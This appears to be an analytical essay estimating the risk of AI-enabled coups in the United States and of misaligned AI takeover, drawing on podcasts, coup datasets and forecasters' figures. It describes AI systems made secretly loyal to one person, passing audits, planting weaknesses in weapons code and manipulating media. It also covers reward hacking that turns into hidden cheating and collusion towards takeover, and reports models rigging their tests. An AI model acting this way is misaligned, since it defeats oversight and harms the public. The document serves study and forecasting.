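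Access could also narrow inside a company. Today many employees use powerful models with few safeguards because their work requires it. If AI takes over the research, they will no longer need this access, and the company will have a defensible security reason to remove it. The chief executive might well keep his. He could also hide how capable the company's AI has become, since few people would be able to contradict him.

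Davidson and his co-authors report evidence against the first kind of narrowing. In one dataset of the most expensive models to train, the number of groups rose from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. The computing power needed to reach any fixed level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, so followers can match earlier frontier models fairly cheaply. Davidson and his co-authors still think the reasons to expect concentration are stronger overall. That judgement depends heavily on the speed-up from automated research, since without it a lead of a few months gives little advantage.

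Even a large lead might not be enough, because a plotter with good advice would still need military force. Davidson told AXRP that it was much less clear whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. The obvious use of that access would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army. Otherwise the plotter would need something closer to science fiction, such as a few automated factories that quickly produce weapons good enough to defeat the existing military.

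The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Davidson had been surprised by studies that put AI near the top of the human range at persuasion, but he expected strategic planning to take longer. An AI gets quick, automatic feedback on whether it was right in coding and mathematics, but a political manoeuvre plays out over months in a complicated society, and it may never be clear why it worked.

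### From the presidency to sole rule

Davidson thinks a president could seize power through singular loyalty alone. In a scenario he described on AXRP, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president insists that the new systems follow the commander-in-chief, arguing that drones have never checked whether an order was legal and shouldn't have to start now. Critics point out that he could use the systems to stage a coup. But he has many supporters and a record of punishing people who cross him, so he gets the systems he wants.

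After that, he can seize power without a brilliant strategy. He starts to ignore court rulings and other limits on his power. When people protest, he orders the drones to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He probably has the drones use only as much force as they need, because he is better off if the public still sees him as legitimate. He replaces uncooperative officials with AI and jails a few who resist, until everyone can see that he is in charge.

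Opponents with equally good AI might not be able to stop this. They could use it for analysis and advice, but they couldn't install it on government-owned robots, and it would have no legal authority to act in place of a government department. The law might not help much either. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is plainly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but the framers never considered a robot army, and he can't be confident that the text rules out one loyal to the president.

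If Congress refused to fund loyal robots, a president could still try to seize power in other ways. Davidson and colleagues describe a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools, who uses them to disable some of his own military's machines and take over the rest. He could also do a lot without the army. Governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully.

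The president's great advantage is that he can act openly. He claims a legitimate reason for each step, so auditors have no secret to expose. But the public can also see what he is doing. Automating an army takes years, and for most of that time it would still include human soldiers loyal to the Constitution. This route is therefore much more plausible if an emergency speeds up the process.

### From a company to a country

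The chief executive of an AI company, by contrast, gets the best AI before anyone else but has no authority over soldiers and no legitimate reason to want any.

Private companies, usually rich American ones operating in poor countries, have occasionally arranged coups. One example is the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". But Davidson couldn't think of an arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He said this was because weapons need soldiers to operate them, who answer to the state, and because armies buy from many suppliers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI ended up designing most of the weapons, that company would no longer need other suppliers to join it.

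The company would still have to get its secret loyalty into the military's AI systems, and Davidson thinks this might be impossible. He expects the military to use hundreds of different AI systems, rather than one, to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, with complicated interactions between them. Contractors would review the designs, perhaps using AI of their own. The military already worries about Chinese spies inside AI companies, so it has good reason to look for this sort of tampering. The danger would be greater if the military were in a hurry, because the AI systems designing its weapons might then reuse the same software everywhere, and a few shared flaws could compromise most of the weapons.

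The executive would also have to decide to secretly make an army's weapons loyal to themselves. Davidson thinks that many executives might find this too egregious, or that checks may make it hard by the time it is feasible. He thinks it quite likely, however, that company leaders will use AI to gain a bit more influence. He cites Elon Musk's changes to the instructions of the chatbot Grok, which Davidson says were meant to make it promote political views that Musk likes.

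But the person committing the act might not see it as egregious. Davidson and his co-authors imagine Nathan Reeves, who heads a US government project to build superintelligent AI and can tell himself at each step towards a coup that he is preventing something worse. First he replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which looks like good management. Then he begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so as a precaution he has every future system made secretly loyal to him. He surrounds the White House only when the president is about to escalate a foreign conflict.

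Finally, the plotter has to trust the AI. Filan asked Davidson whether someone running an AI company, who already has a pleasant life, would accept a 5% chance of handing the country to a machine if he were 95% sure that the AI was loyal to him. Davidson wasn't convinced that this would stop many people. He argued that a company that releases a system widely has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and that making the system secretly loyal might not add much to that risk. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to deploy the AI faster than he otherwise would, and that an executive worried about misalignment might hesitate to do so.

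### A takeover without any soldiers

The scenario that Kastner published with the AI Futures Project largely avoids the military problem. It begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, which has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human. The chief executive fears the government will nationalise his company or regulate it out of existence, and he wonders whether he could make its AI secretly loyal to him. He doesn't know how, and he doesn't dare ask an engineer to help with something so close to treason. But AI already does most of the company's research, and he has a private version of it that never refuses a request. He gets the remaining permissions from a few submissive employees by claiming to be hunting for spies.

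The AI is already working for the chief executive when the president sets up a committee to oversee it. The AI helps persuade the government to merge the rival companies' computing power into OpenBrain. The rivals insist on auditing the AI for hidden loyalties, but it passes because it is too far ahead of their systems. When the Pentagon asks it to write software for autonomous weapons, it leaves hidden weaknesses in the code.

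The chief executive never uses them. The AI writes his speeches, makes social media slightly more favorable to him, and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and appoints him as a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, until the president has the title but none of the power.

In the comments on the scenario, one reader objected that this sort of manipulation is too weak. He guessed that subtle media bias and sabotage could improve the chief executive's odds by a factor of ten at most, and he thought that the odds were very low to begin with. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the starting point matters a great deal:

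| Chance without the manipulation | Chance after multiplying the odds by ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |

As a comparison, the reader doubted that TikTok could have put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power, even if its owners had tried. Many people are competing hard for power, and he thought the losers would notice something was wrong. The AI would then have to act fairly blatantly and cover it up, which is a different plan with different risks. Another reader pointed out that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but little sign that the same methods can get a particular person to do a particular thing.

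Kastner replied that the AI would be influencing everyone at once, with messages tailored to each person, and that the chief executive would start out famous and get much of the credit for the AI's achievements. Someone else argued that the AI needn't be vastly better than people at politics, because millions of copies of a merely expert political operator might have an advantage, just as a million robots that were merely expert fighters could probably beat an army. The objector, still unpersuaded, answered that if fame and technical success already gave the chief executive a 10% chance, the secret loyalty was hardly the important factor.

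The objector had missed that, in the timeline Kastner's story follows, the AI is "wildly superhuman" at politics by the end of 2027. He conceded that the plan would have a better than even chance of working with an AI like that. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much political skill AI will have, and about how much a weaker system could achieve. The objection seems right for an AI that is only as good as the best human strategists and has to remain subtle. A chief executive with such an AI might need the weapons after all, and would then face the military obstacles that Davidson described.

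### Where the 10% comes from

When Filan asked AXRP's guest to justify his 10%, Davidson divided the path to a coup into likely and unlikely parts. He thought it likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that either they or the government would have great power over how it was used, and that company leaders would want to increase their influence. He was much less sure about two further steps. An executive would have to do something egregious before the world put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work technically. He suggested 40% for each:

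0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%.

That is higher than 10%, but Davidson only said that it was in the same rough range. The gap could be explained by the likely steps not being certain. If the probability that they all happen is about 63%, as it would be for four separate steps at 89% each, the total falls to 10%. Davidson didn't do this calculation, so it only shows that his figures can be made consistent.

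He then wondered about adding the company and presidential routes together. Simple addition would turn 16% into 32%, but it counts the cases where both routes would have worked twice. If the routes are independent and have probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

With 16% for each route this gives about 29%, and with 10% for each it gives 19%.

The routes aren't really independent, though, because both need very capable AI and good safeguards could block both. Suppose they share one step that has a 40% chance of happening, such as the world failing to put effective checks in place in time. Neither route can succeed without that step, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than it would be if the routes were independent.

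| What the two routes have in common | Each route at 16% | Each route at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| One step at 40% | 26% | 17.5% |
| Every step | 16% | 10% |

One route could also block another. A president who had taken control of the country's AI would leave a chief executive little AI to seize power with. If only one route could ever be open at a time, simple addition would be correct, and the totals would be 32% and 20%.

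Doubling the figure also assumes, without evidence, that the presidential route is as likely as the company route. Davidson's 10% may be an estimate for companies alone, because the two uncertain steps he described belong mainly to that route. A company executive would have to decide on a secret loyalty and then get it into military equipment, while a president wouldn't need to do either. The chance of the presidential route would then still have to be added. If the two routes are independent, a 5% chance for the presidential route brings the total to about 15%, and a 20% chance brings it to 28%.

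Small changes to the guesses matter just as much. If each uncertain step has a 30% chance, the product is 9%. At 50%, the highest Davidson was willing to go, it is 25%. If the estimate for AI takeover stays at 10%, most of these totals would make a coup in the United States more likely than an AI takeover. But AI takeover can presumably also happen in more than one way, and Davidson didn't go through its steps.

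## What the history of coups and democratic decline says about the odds

Davidson's guess that the United States would have a 2% chance of a coup over 30 years without AI is the one figure in his comparison that anyone can check against a historical record. Political scientists usually work with yearly rates, so it helps to convert it. If the risk is the same every year, a chance P over 30 years corresponds to a yearly chance of

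1 − (1 − P)^(1/30).

The 2% chance works out to about 0.07% a year, or roughly one coup every 1,500 years. The 10% chance with AI works out to about 0.35% a year, or roughly one every 285 years.

An even rate is a poor fit for the second figure because Davidson expects the danger from AI to last only about four years. If those years fall within the 30-year period and account for all of the extra risk, the annual chance during them is about 2.1%. That is close to the rate of successful coups in the average country since 1950.

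### Coups in the average country

The global rate comes from a dataset that the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still update. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* finds 491 coup attempts in the data since 1950, about half of them successful, across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). The average country therefore had roughly a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and a 2% chance of a successful one. A 2% annual chance amounts to about 45% over 30 years. Davidson's baseline risk for the United States is about one-thirtieth of that.

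Coup attempts are unevenly spread across countries, which an average doesn't show. *Powell-Thyne coup data (V2015.09.30)*, which stops in 2015, lists 23 attempts in Bolivia, 20 in Argentina and 14 in Sudan, out of 474 in total.

Counts also depend on what researchers include. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 were conspiracies. Including the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. In an earlier update, the Cline Center added 47 events after checking its data against Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*.

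About half of coup attempts succeed, whichever count one uses, but plotters mostly try when they already think their chances are good, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. So a general picked at random wouldn't necessarily have an even chance.

These data leave out much of what Davidson fears, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a president who seizes total power hasn't staged a coup, because a coup must unseat the sitting leader. The chief executive of an AI company who seizes power hasn't staged one either, unless he has allies inside the state. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) find that soldiers led most of the coups in their dataset *Coup leaders*, which covers 1950 to 2020, and that civilians led only a small number.

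### Rich, old democracies

For the United States, a better question is how often democracies like it have ended by any route. Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to answer it in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), using data going back to the 1800s. He found that 73% of breakdowns on one widely used measure happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 a head. In his models, doubling a country's income is associated with about a 40% lower risk of an anti-democratic coup and about a one-third lower risk of its own leaders dismantling democracy. A long history of democracy is generally associated with lower risk too.

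He then used the models to estimate the yearly risk for a country with the income and history of the United States. The estimates depend on whose definition of democracy he used. Polity, Freedom House, V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) and the Lexical Index are projects that rate countries' political systems. The last column below converts his yearly figures to the risk over 30 years.

| Event | Yearly chance | Over 30 years |
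|---|---|---|
| US stops being a democracy (Polity) | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| US stops being a democracy (V-Dem) | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| US stops being "free" (Freedom House) | 0.6% | 17% |
| US stops being an electoral democracy (Lexical Index) | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |
| Davidson's coup without AI | 0.07% | 2% |
| Davidson's coup with AI | 0.35% | 10% |

The V-Dem row matches Davidson's 2% almost exactly, which is better support than one would expect for an estimate he qualified with "maybe" and "or something." The Freedom House row is much higher, partly because a country can stop being "free" without becoming a dictatorship. The Lexical Index figure is implausibly small.

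Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and his tests show why. He fitted a simpler model to data up to 1999 and used it to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The prediction was within two of the true number on three of the four measures, but on V-Dem's measure the model predicted 19 failures and there were 40.

A cruder check that avoids the modelling comes from a personal blog post, Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*. It counts 1,076 country-years in countries that had been democratic for at least 50 years, and finds no breakdowns. The chance of such a record would be about 48% if the true risk were 0.07% a year, but only about 2% if it were 0.35%. So before accounting for AI, the record strongly favours the 2% figure (0.07% a year) over the 10% figure (0.35% a year).

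But the 1,076 years come from a small group of countries that shared much of the same history, so they provide less evidence than 1,076 independent trials would. The absence of breakdowns also depends on the dataset. Treisman lists Greece in 1915 as a breakdown after 52 years and Venezuela in 2008 as one after 51. A single breakdown in 1,076 years would suggest a risk of nearly 3% over 30 years.

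### Why a few soldiers can be enough

These statistics don't explain why military coups are so rare in established democracies. Davidson's point that plotters succeed by changing what soldiers expect of one another comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarised on AXRP.

Before a coup, soldiers may hate the government and still enforce its orders, because they expect their colleagues to arrest anyone who doesn't. Afterwards, the same fear protects the new rulers. Both situations are stable, and the plotters have to move the army from one to the other. When they announce victory on the radio, they claim the support of senior generals rather than of every citizen, because that is easier to believe. The longer nobody contradicts them, the more believable the claim becomes. Another common method is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone in the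 room has already agreed to the coup, and wait. If no one objects, each commander concludes that the others have agreed.

A toy calculation shows how little loyalty can matter. Suppose an officer values backing the old government at 1, and ending up on the losing side would cost him 10. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, and his own choice won't affect the outcome, he does better to join when

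p > 1/2 + 1/(2 × 10) = 55%.

He prefers the old government, but he'll desert it once the coup looks slightly more likely than not to win. If he valued the government at 5, he would stay loyal until he thought the coup had a 75% chance of winning. If he valued it at 10 or more, he would never join the coup.

In the United States, soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and, as Davidson points out, expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation may matter as much as the loyalty itself. A general who announced a coup on the radio would probably sound deluded, so p would stay near zero and even weakly loyal officers would refuse to join.

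A minority of an army can win only while the majority don't know how many others agree with them. Filan objected that two thirds of an army should beat one third, and Davidson agreed, provided the two thirds know that they are all on the same side.

Machines could remove that uncertainty in either direction. Robots built to obey a president don't need persuading, and if soldiers know about them, every human officer's estimate of p rises before the president has done anything illegal. A fairly small robot force could therefore bring a much larger human force over to the president's side. Secretly loyal machines wouldn't have this effect until their loyalty became known.

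On the other hand, a robot that puts the law first has no career or family to protect, so it has no reason to join the likely winner. It would keep resisting after the plotters' radio broadcast. If such machines could also confirm within seconds which side the others were on, isolating each commander would no longer work. Which of these happens depends on the machines' instructions, and past coups offer no evidence about what those will be.

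### Venezuela and Hungary

Established democracies have a worse record against executive coups than against military ones. On the Polity measure, military coups ended 44% of the democracies that failed and elected leaders dismantled 49%. On Freedom House's measure, which starts in 1972, the figures are 23% and 76%. Treisman attributes the shift toward elected leaders to a steep fall in military coups, since elected leaders aren't dismantling democracies unusually often by historical standards.

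Venezuela is the main evidence that long experience of democracy isn't enough to protect it. Its democracy ended in 2008 after 51 years, according to the Lexical Index. Davidson recounts that opponents had enough power to jail the head of state briefly, but he got out, won re-election and became an autocrat.

Hungary is the main evidence that wealth doesn't guarantee a democracy's survival. Treisman had reported on Good Authority, a political science site, that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000 per person. His 2021 paper put the highest income at about $26,000, because Freedom House and V-Dem both judged that Hungary had stopped being a democracy in 2018, about eight years after its decline began. The other two measures apparently didn't count Hungary as a failure, since the richest failures he lists for them are poorer countries.

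Neither decline seems to have depended on the public turning against democracy. Treisman found that in both countries, popular support for democracy tended to be higher when the quality of democracy was lower. In Davidson's general account of executive coups, leaders do need enough loyalists to fill the courts and the legislature, and AI could make this requirement easier to meet.

### The United States since 2025

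In 2018, income per person in the United States was $55,000, more than twice Hungary's when its democracy failed. Treisman calculated that American output would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the risk of democratic breakdown to match Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), the published version of his paper, still calls the probability of an American breakdown extremely low.

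Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) are far more alarmed in *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey, and no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy. On their liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes checks on the executive as well as elections, the country fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st in the world in a single year. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, while the courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. They estimate that a decline of this size took more than four years in Viktor Orbán's Hungary and about a decade in Turkey.

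One of Treisman's models estimated the risk of exactly that loss of status, and he described the recent American risk as extremely low on every measure. A single rare event can't refute the model, but it should lower confidence in it.

Treisman's view that age protects a democracy also has serious critics. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied only the recent wave of erosion by elected leaders. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, their summary for the American Federation of Teachers, reports that old democracies were almost immune to military coups in the twentieth century but that age has done little to protect them from this wave. Higher national income gave some protection, though less consistently than low inequality. Treisman found no such effect of inequality, but his tests of it covered only about 1960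 to 2014 and combined military coups with erosion by elected leaders. Rau and Stokes's narrower sample is probably the better guide to a question about American presidents in the next few decades.

The V-Dem numbers warrant some caution. They rest on expert judgement, and Treisman complains that another V-Dem measure rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994. Nord and colleagues also regard the 2024 American elections as free and fair, and they won't reassess the country's elections until after the 2026 midterms. Decline can also reverse, as it did in Poland, which lost its liberal democracy status in 2016 under a nationalist government. Voters removed that government in 2023, and by 2025 Poland had recovered much, but not all, of what it had lost.

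Based on this evidence, a 2% chance of a coup over 30 years looks about right for a rich, old democracy, though high if it counts only military coups. It now looks low for an executive coup in the United States.

The effect of a higher baseline on the 10% depends on whether AI multiplies the existing risk or adds to it. If AI multiplies the risk by five, a baseline of 5% becomes 25%. If AI adds eight percentage points, the total is 13%. Multiplying makes more sense for a president who is already weakening Congress and could use AI to help, while adding makes more sense for the head of a company, whose chance of seizing the country without AI is roughly zero.

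### Whether 10% is too high

Sceptics can object that nothing like this has happened to a country as rich and as long democratic as the United States, so Davidson's 10% estimate needs very strong evidence. In Treisman's figures, which here use the Polity measure of democracy, the failed democracy with the lowest estimated risk was Greece in 1949, at nearly five times the American risk in 2018. A fivefold increase would therefore take the United States only to the edge of the range in which democracies have failed. Chile in 1972 had 234 times the American risk. A fivefold rise is small compared with these differences between countries, though sceptics can fairly ask why AI should cause any rise at all.

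Davidson answers that military coups in mature democracies are rare because soldiers and officials refuse to take part, but AI could do their jobs. This fits a standard explanation that rich democracies last because educated, well-connected citizens are harder to control and better at resisting power grabs. If that is why they last, the protection could weaken when a government stops needing those citizens, even if the country stays rich.

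The resource curse is the closest thing to a test. Treisman found that democracies with more oil and gas income failed more often on the Freedom House measure. But a tenfold increase in that income only about doubled the risk, and the effect wasn't statistically significant on the other measures. This is fairly weak support for Davidson, though oil states still need human soldiers and police, so they show only part of what AI might change.

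The historical models are a poor guide to the effect of an AI boom, because they include no country that grew rich without relying on its workers and soldiers. In the Polity version, each extra percentage point of economic growth is associated with about an 8% lower risk of breakdown, so an AI boom that added ten points would cut the predicted risk by more than half. But past booms made most people more prosperous without making them replaceable, and we can't tell from these models whether growth would still lower the risk if AI did make them replaceable.

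The objection does hold against anyone who applies the 10% to a period before AI can replace those people. Until then, the military can still stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, and the historical rates are the best guide for military coups.

Misaligned AI takeover has no historical rate. There is no list of successful and failed takeovers comparable to Powell and Thyne's list of coups, so there is no way to check whether takeovers are rarer in rich countries. The absence of takeovers so far is little reassurance, because for nearly all of history no AI could have attempted one. History can inform perhaps two of the ten points in Davidson's estimate for a coup. The other eight, and all ten for a takeover, depend on arguments about what AI systems will be able to do and who or what will direct them.

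## What a misaligned takeover requires and how likely people think it is

AI takeover has no historical rate, so an estimate of its likelihood has to come from considering the steps it would require. Someone first has to build sufficiently capable AI. The AI has to acquire goals its developers didn't intend and seek power to achieve them. People have to miss this or fail to stop it in time. Then the AI's attempt to take control has to succeed. Davidson's three-step version doesn't treat the human response as a separate step, but it should be one because forecasters' estimates depend heavily on it.

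### From cheating to taking over

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described one route to a misaligned takeover in detail in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* in summer 2026. It starts with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts a task many times and training makes whatever it did on the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so if the system can get a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training may reinforce the cheating.

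Developers catch some reward hacking and train against it, but Greenblatt worries about the reward hacking they miss. As AI systems take over more of the research, people will understand less of it, and training will keep rewarding the cheats that nobody can detect. The systems could then learn to cheat only when humans won't find out. If people discover a cheat months later and train against that too, the systems may learn to hide their cheating for longer.

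Eventually, large teams of superhuman AIs run the AI companies and much of the economy, and they still want something like a high score. An AI told to develop a better model might find it easier to seize control of the company and fake the results. Once one AI tries to take over, others see a good opportunity to join in.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why such an AI wouldn't just hack the server that stores its score and stop there. Greenblatt answered that companies would secure their servers and train AIs not to do this, which might favour AIs that plan further ahead. Other AIs might want to do the task they were given, such as designing a better iPhone, and be willing to take over the world to do it. If taking over were easy enough, an AI might do it just to keep its options open. These answers apply only at a late stage, when taking over the world has become easier than the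 alternatives.

A takeover could also start with a fairly small number of AIs in charge of aligning the next model, which could give it their own values instead. Or AIs that share a memory people can't read could use it to agree on a plan to lie in wait. Greenblatt thinks that if a takeover happens, it will quite likely be for some odd reason that he and Patel never discussed. Any one story is therefore less likely than a takeover of some kind.

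Greenblatt has suggested that AIs could complete a takeover by quickly inventing decisive military technology, manipulating people, or escaping and building their own industrial base. He doubts that people could keep control of vastly superhuman AIs if all of them were misaligned. Unlike human plotters, copies of an AI may not have to recruit accomplices who might talk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

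The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put numbers on a chain like this. In 2021 he estimated the chance that all of these would be true by 2070:

1. Powerful AI that can make and carry out plans is possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build it.
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
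5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

He arrived at about 5%. His figures for the last three premises were 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier ones held. Multiplied together they give

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.247, or about 25%,

so the first three must come to about 20% between them. By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10%.

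Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, later assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. They gave the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, and put the overall probability at 1%. Their biggest disagreement with Carlsmith by far, a factor of eight, was over whether misaligned AI that was already causing serious trouble would go on to disempower everyone. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their estimates.

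Asked a simpler question, the same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. That comes to 2.4%, more than twice their answer for the six premises. The later deadline could explain the difference, but so could the smaller number of steps.

Several of Carlsmith's reviewers thought that breaking the risk into steps made it look too small. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland noted a similar complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought it more natural to see many separate ways to fail.

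The estimated chance of a takeover can depend heavily on how the question is framed. Suppose a takeover requires six things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of a takeover is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. If safety instead requires six things to go right, again with an 80% chance each, the chance of safety is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. The multiplication is valid in both cases, but someone who makes each step a little too low out of caution will get a total that is much too low. In Carlsmith's framing, that error makes the world look safer than it is.

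### Estimates since 2023

Shlegeris's 35% over ten years is close to Greenblatt's latest figure. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt put the chance of AI takeover by 2040 at "maybe around 35 or 40%", counting every scenario that people would recognise as a takeover if they were around to do so. The two work together at Redwood Research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

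Both figures are probabilities of takeover, not extinction. Greenblatt has guessed that if AI takes over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of literal human extinction within 300 years. Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying his 35% by that 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction. The 35% is the number to compare with the probability of a coup, since a coup doesn't have to kill everyone to count either.

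Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave an earlier estimate in 2023, which Longterm Wiki summarises as a 22% chance of AI takeover overall. He attributed 15 percentage points of this to AI systems built by humans, which leaves 7 for later systems built by AI. Someone who counted only human-built systems would therefore report a figure about a third lower, even if they agreed with all of Christiano's estimates.

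In his June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humans. The estimate has no deadline and excludes AIs that would take control but keep people alive.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Period | Figure |
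|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, then over 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2023 | The same | By 2070 | 1% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | None given | 22% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | 35% |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | AI takeover | By 2040 | 35–40% |
| Alexander | 2026 | First AIs past the point of no return want humanity gone | None given | 20% |

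The best-known estimates are less useful here because they cover more than misaligned takeover. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or any loss of human control. A catastrophe could also come from people using AI as a weapon. Hinton says that anyone who offers a probability like this is making a wild guess. These odds reached a huge audience in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

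Officials are worried too, but their answers are even harder to compare. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, over half of respondents said the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable. A respondent could give that answer whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, depending on how much risk they would accept.

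A commenter on Carlsmith's post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that some people are more optimistic than others, which distorts comparisons between forecasters more than comparisons between one forecaster's own estimates. Davidson's equal figures for a coup and a takeover are therefore more informative than the gap between his 10% and Shlegeris's 35%.

### What separates 10% from 35%

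Neither Davidson nor Shlegeris has published a probability for each step behind his takeover figure, so readers have to infer why the figures differ. Different expectations about when superhuman AI will arrive probably can't explain the gap. If Shlegeris thinks there is a 70% chance of superhuman AI within ten years, his 35% implies that such AI would take over half the time. Davidson's 10% would imply the same only if he put the chance of superhuman AI at 20%. Unless many coups use weaker AI, his 10% for a coup would then imply about a 50% chance of a coup in the United States if superhuman AI arrives, which is far more alarming than anything he has said.

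The gap between Davidson's 10% and Shlegeris's 35% more likely comes from different expectations about how well people will respond. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover under five levels of effort to prevent it. The risk ran from 7% under Plan A, the most ambitious, to 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power and little support. Both estimates fall within this range. Two people who agreed with Greenblatt on every technical question could give either number, depending on how seriously they expect companies and governments to take the problem.

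Other forecasters also think a takeover is more likely if people do less to prevent it. Christiano gave the AI systems humans build a 15% chance of taking over given the efforts he expected, and a 50% chance if nobody tried to prevent it. Alexander's 20% estimate assumes that companies keep working on safety as much as they do now. He would say 50% if they did only what ordinary corporate incentives encourage.

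A made-up example shows how much this one step can do:

| Step | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds capable AI | 70% | 70% |
| It has unintended goals and seeks power | 80% | 80% |
| People fail to notice or stop it in time | 25% | 90% |
| It succeeds | 70% | 70% |
| Takeover | 10% | 35% |

This works because the example already assumes that AI will probably seek power. Someone who gave that step 50%, and the next two 50% and 60%, would also get about 10%, but couldn't reach 35% by changing only one of these estimates. Even if they were certain that people would fail to stop the AI, their total would be only 21%. They would also have to think the AI more likely to have dangerous goals or more likely to succeed. In practice, people often revise several estimates together, since misalignment that is hard to prevent is probably also hard to notice.

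### How AI systems behaved in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is much better for some steps than for others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) splits one of Carlsmith's premises into two claims. The first is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. The second is that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. For example, an AI that lies about having finished its work is misaligned but may not seek power.

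Greenblatt recalls that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in almost cartoonish ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write code that contained the answers needed to pass its tests. When users asked either model to fix the cheating, it often cheated again. Greenblatt expected such behaviour to become rarer and the worst cases to become more serious. He says this is roughly what happened, except for a recent increase that surprised him. By his reading of the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), several kinds of misaligned behaviour were more common in that model than in GPT-5.5.

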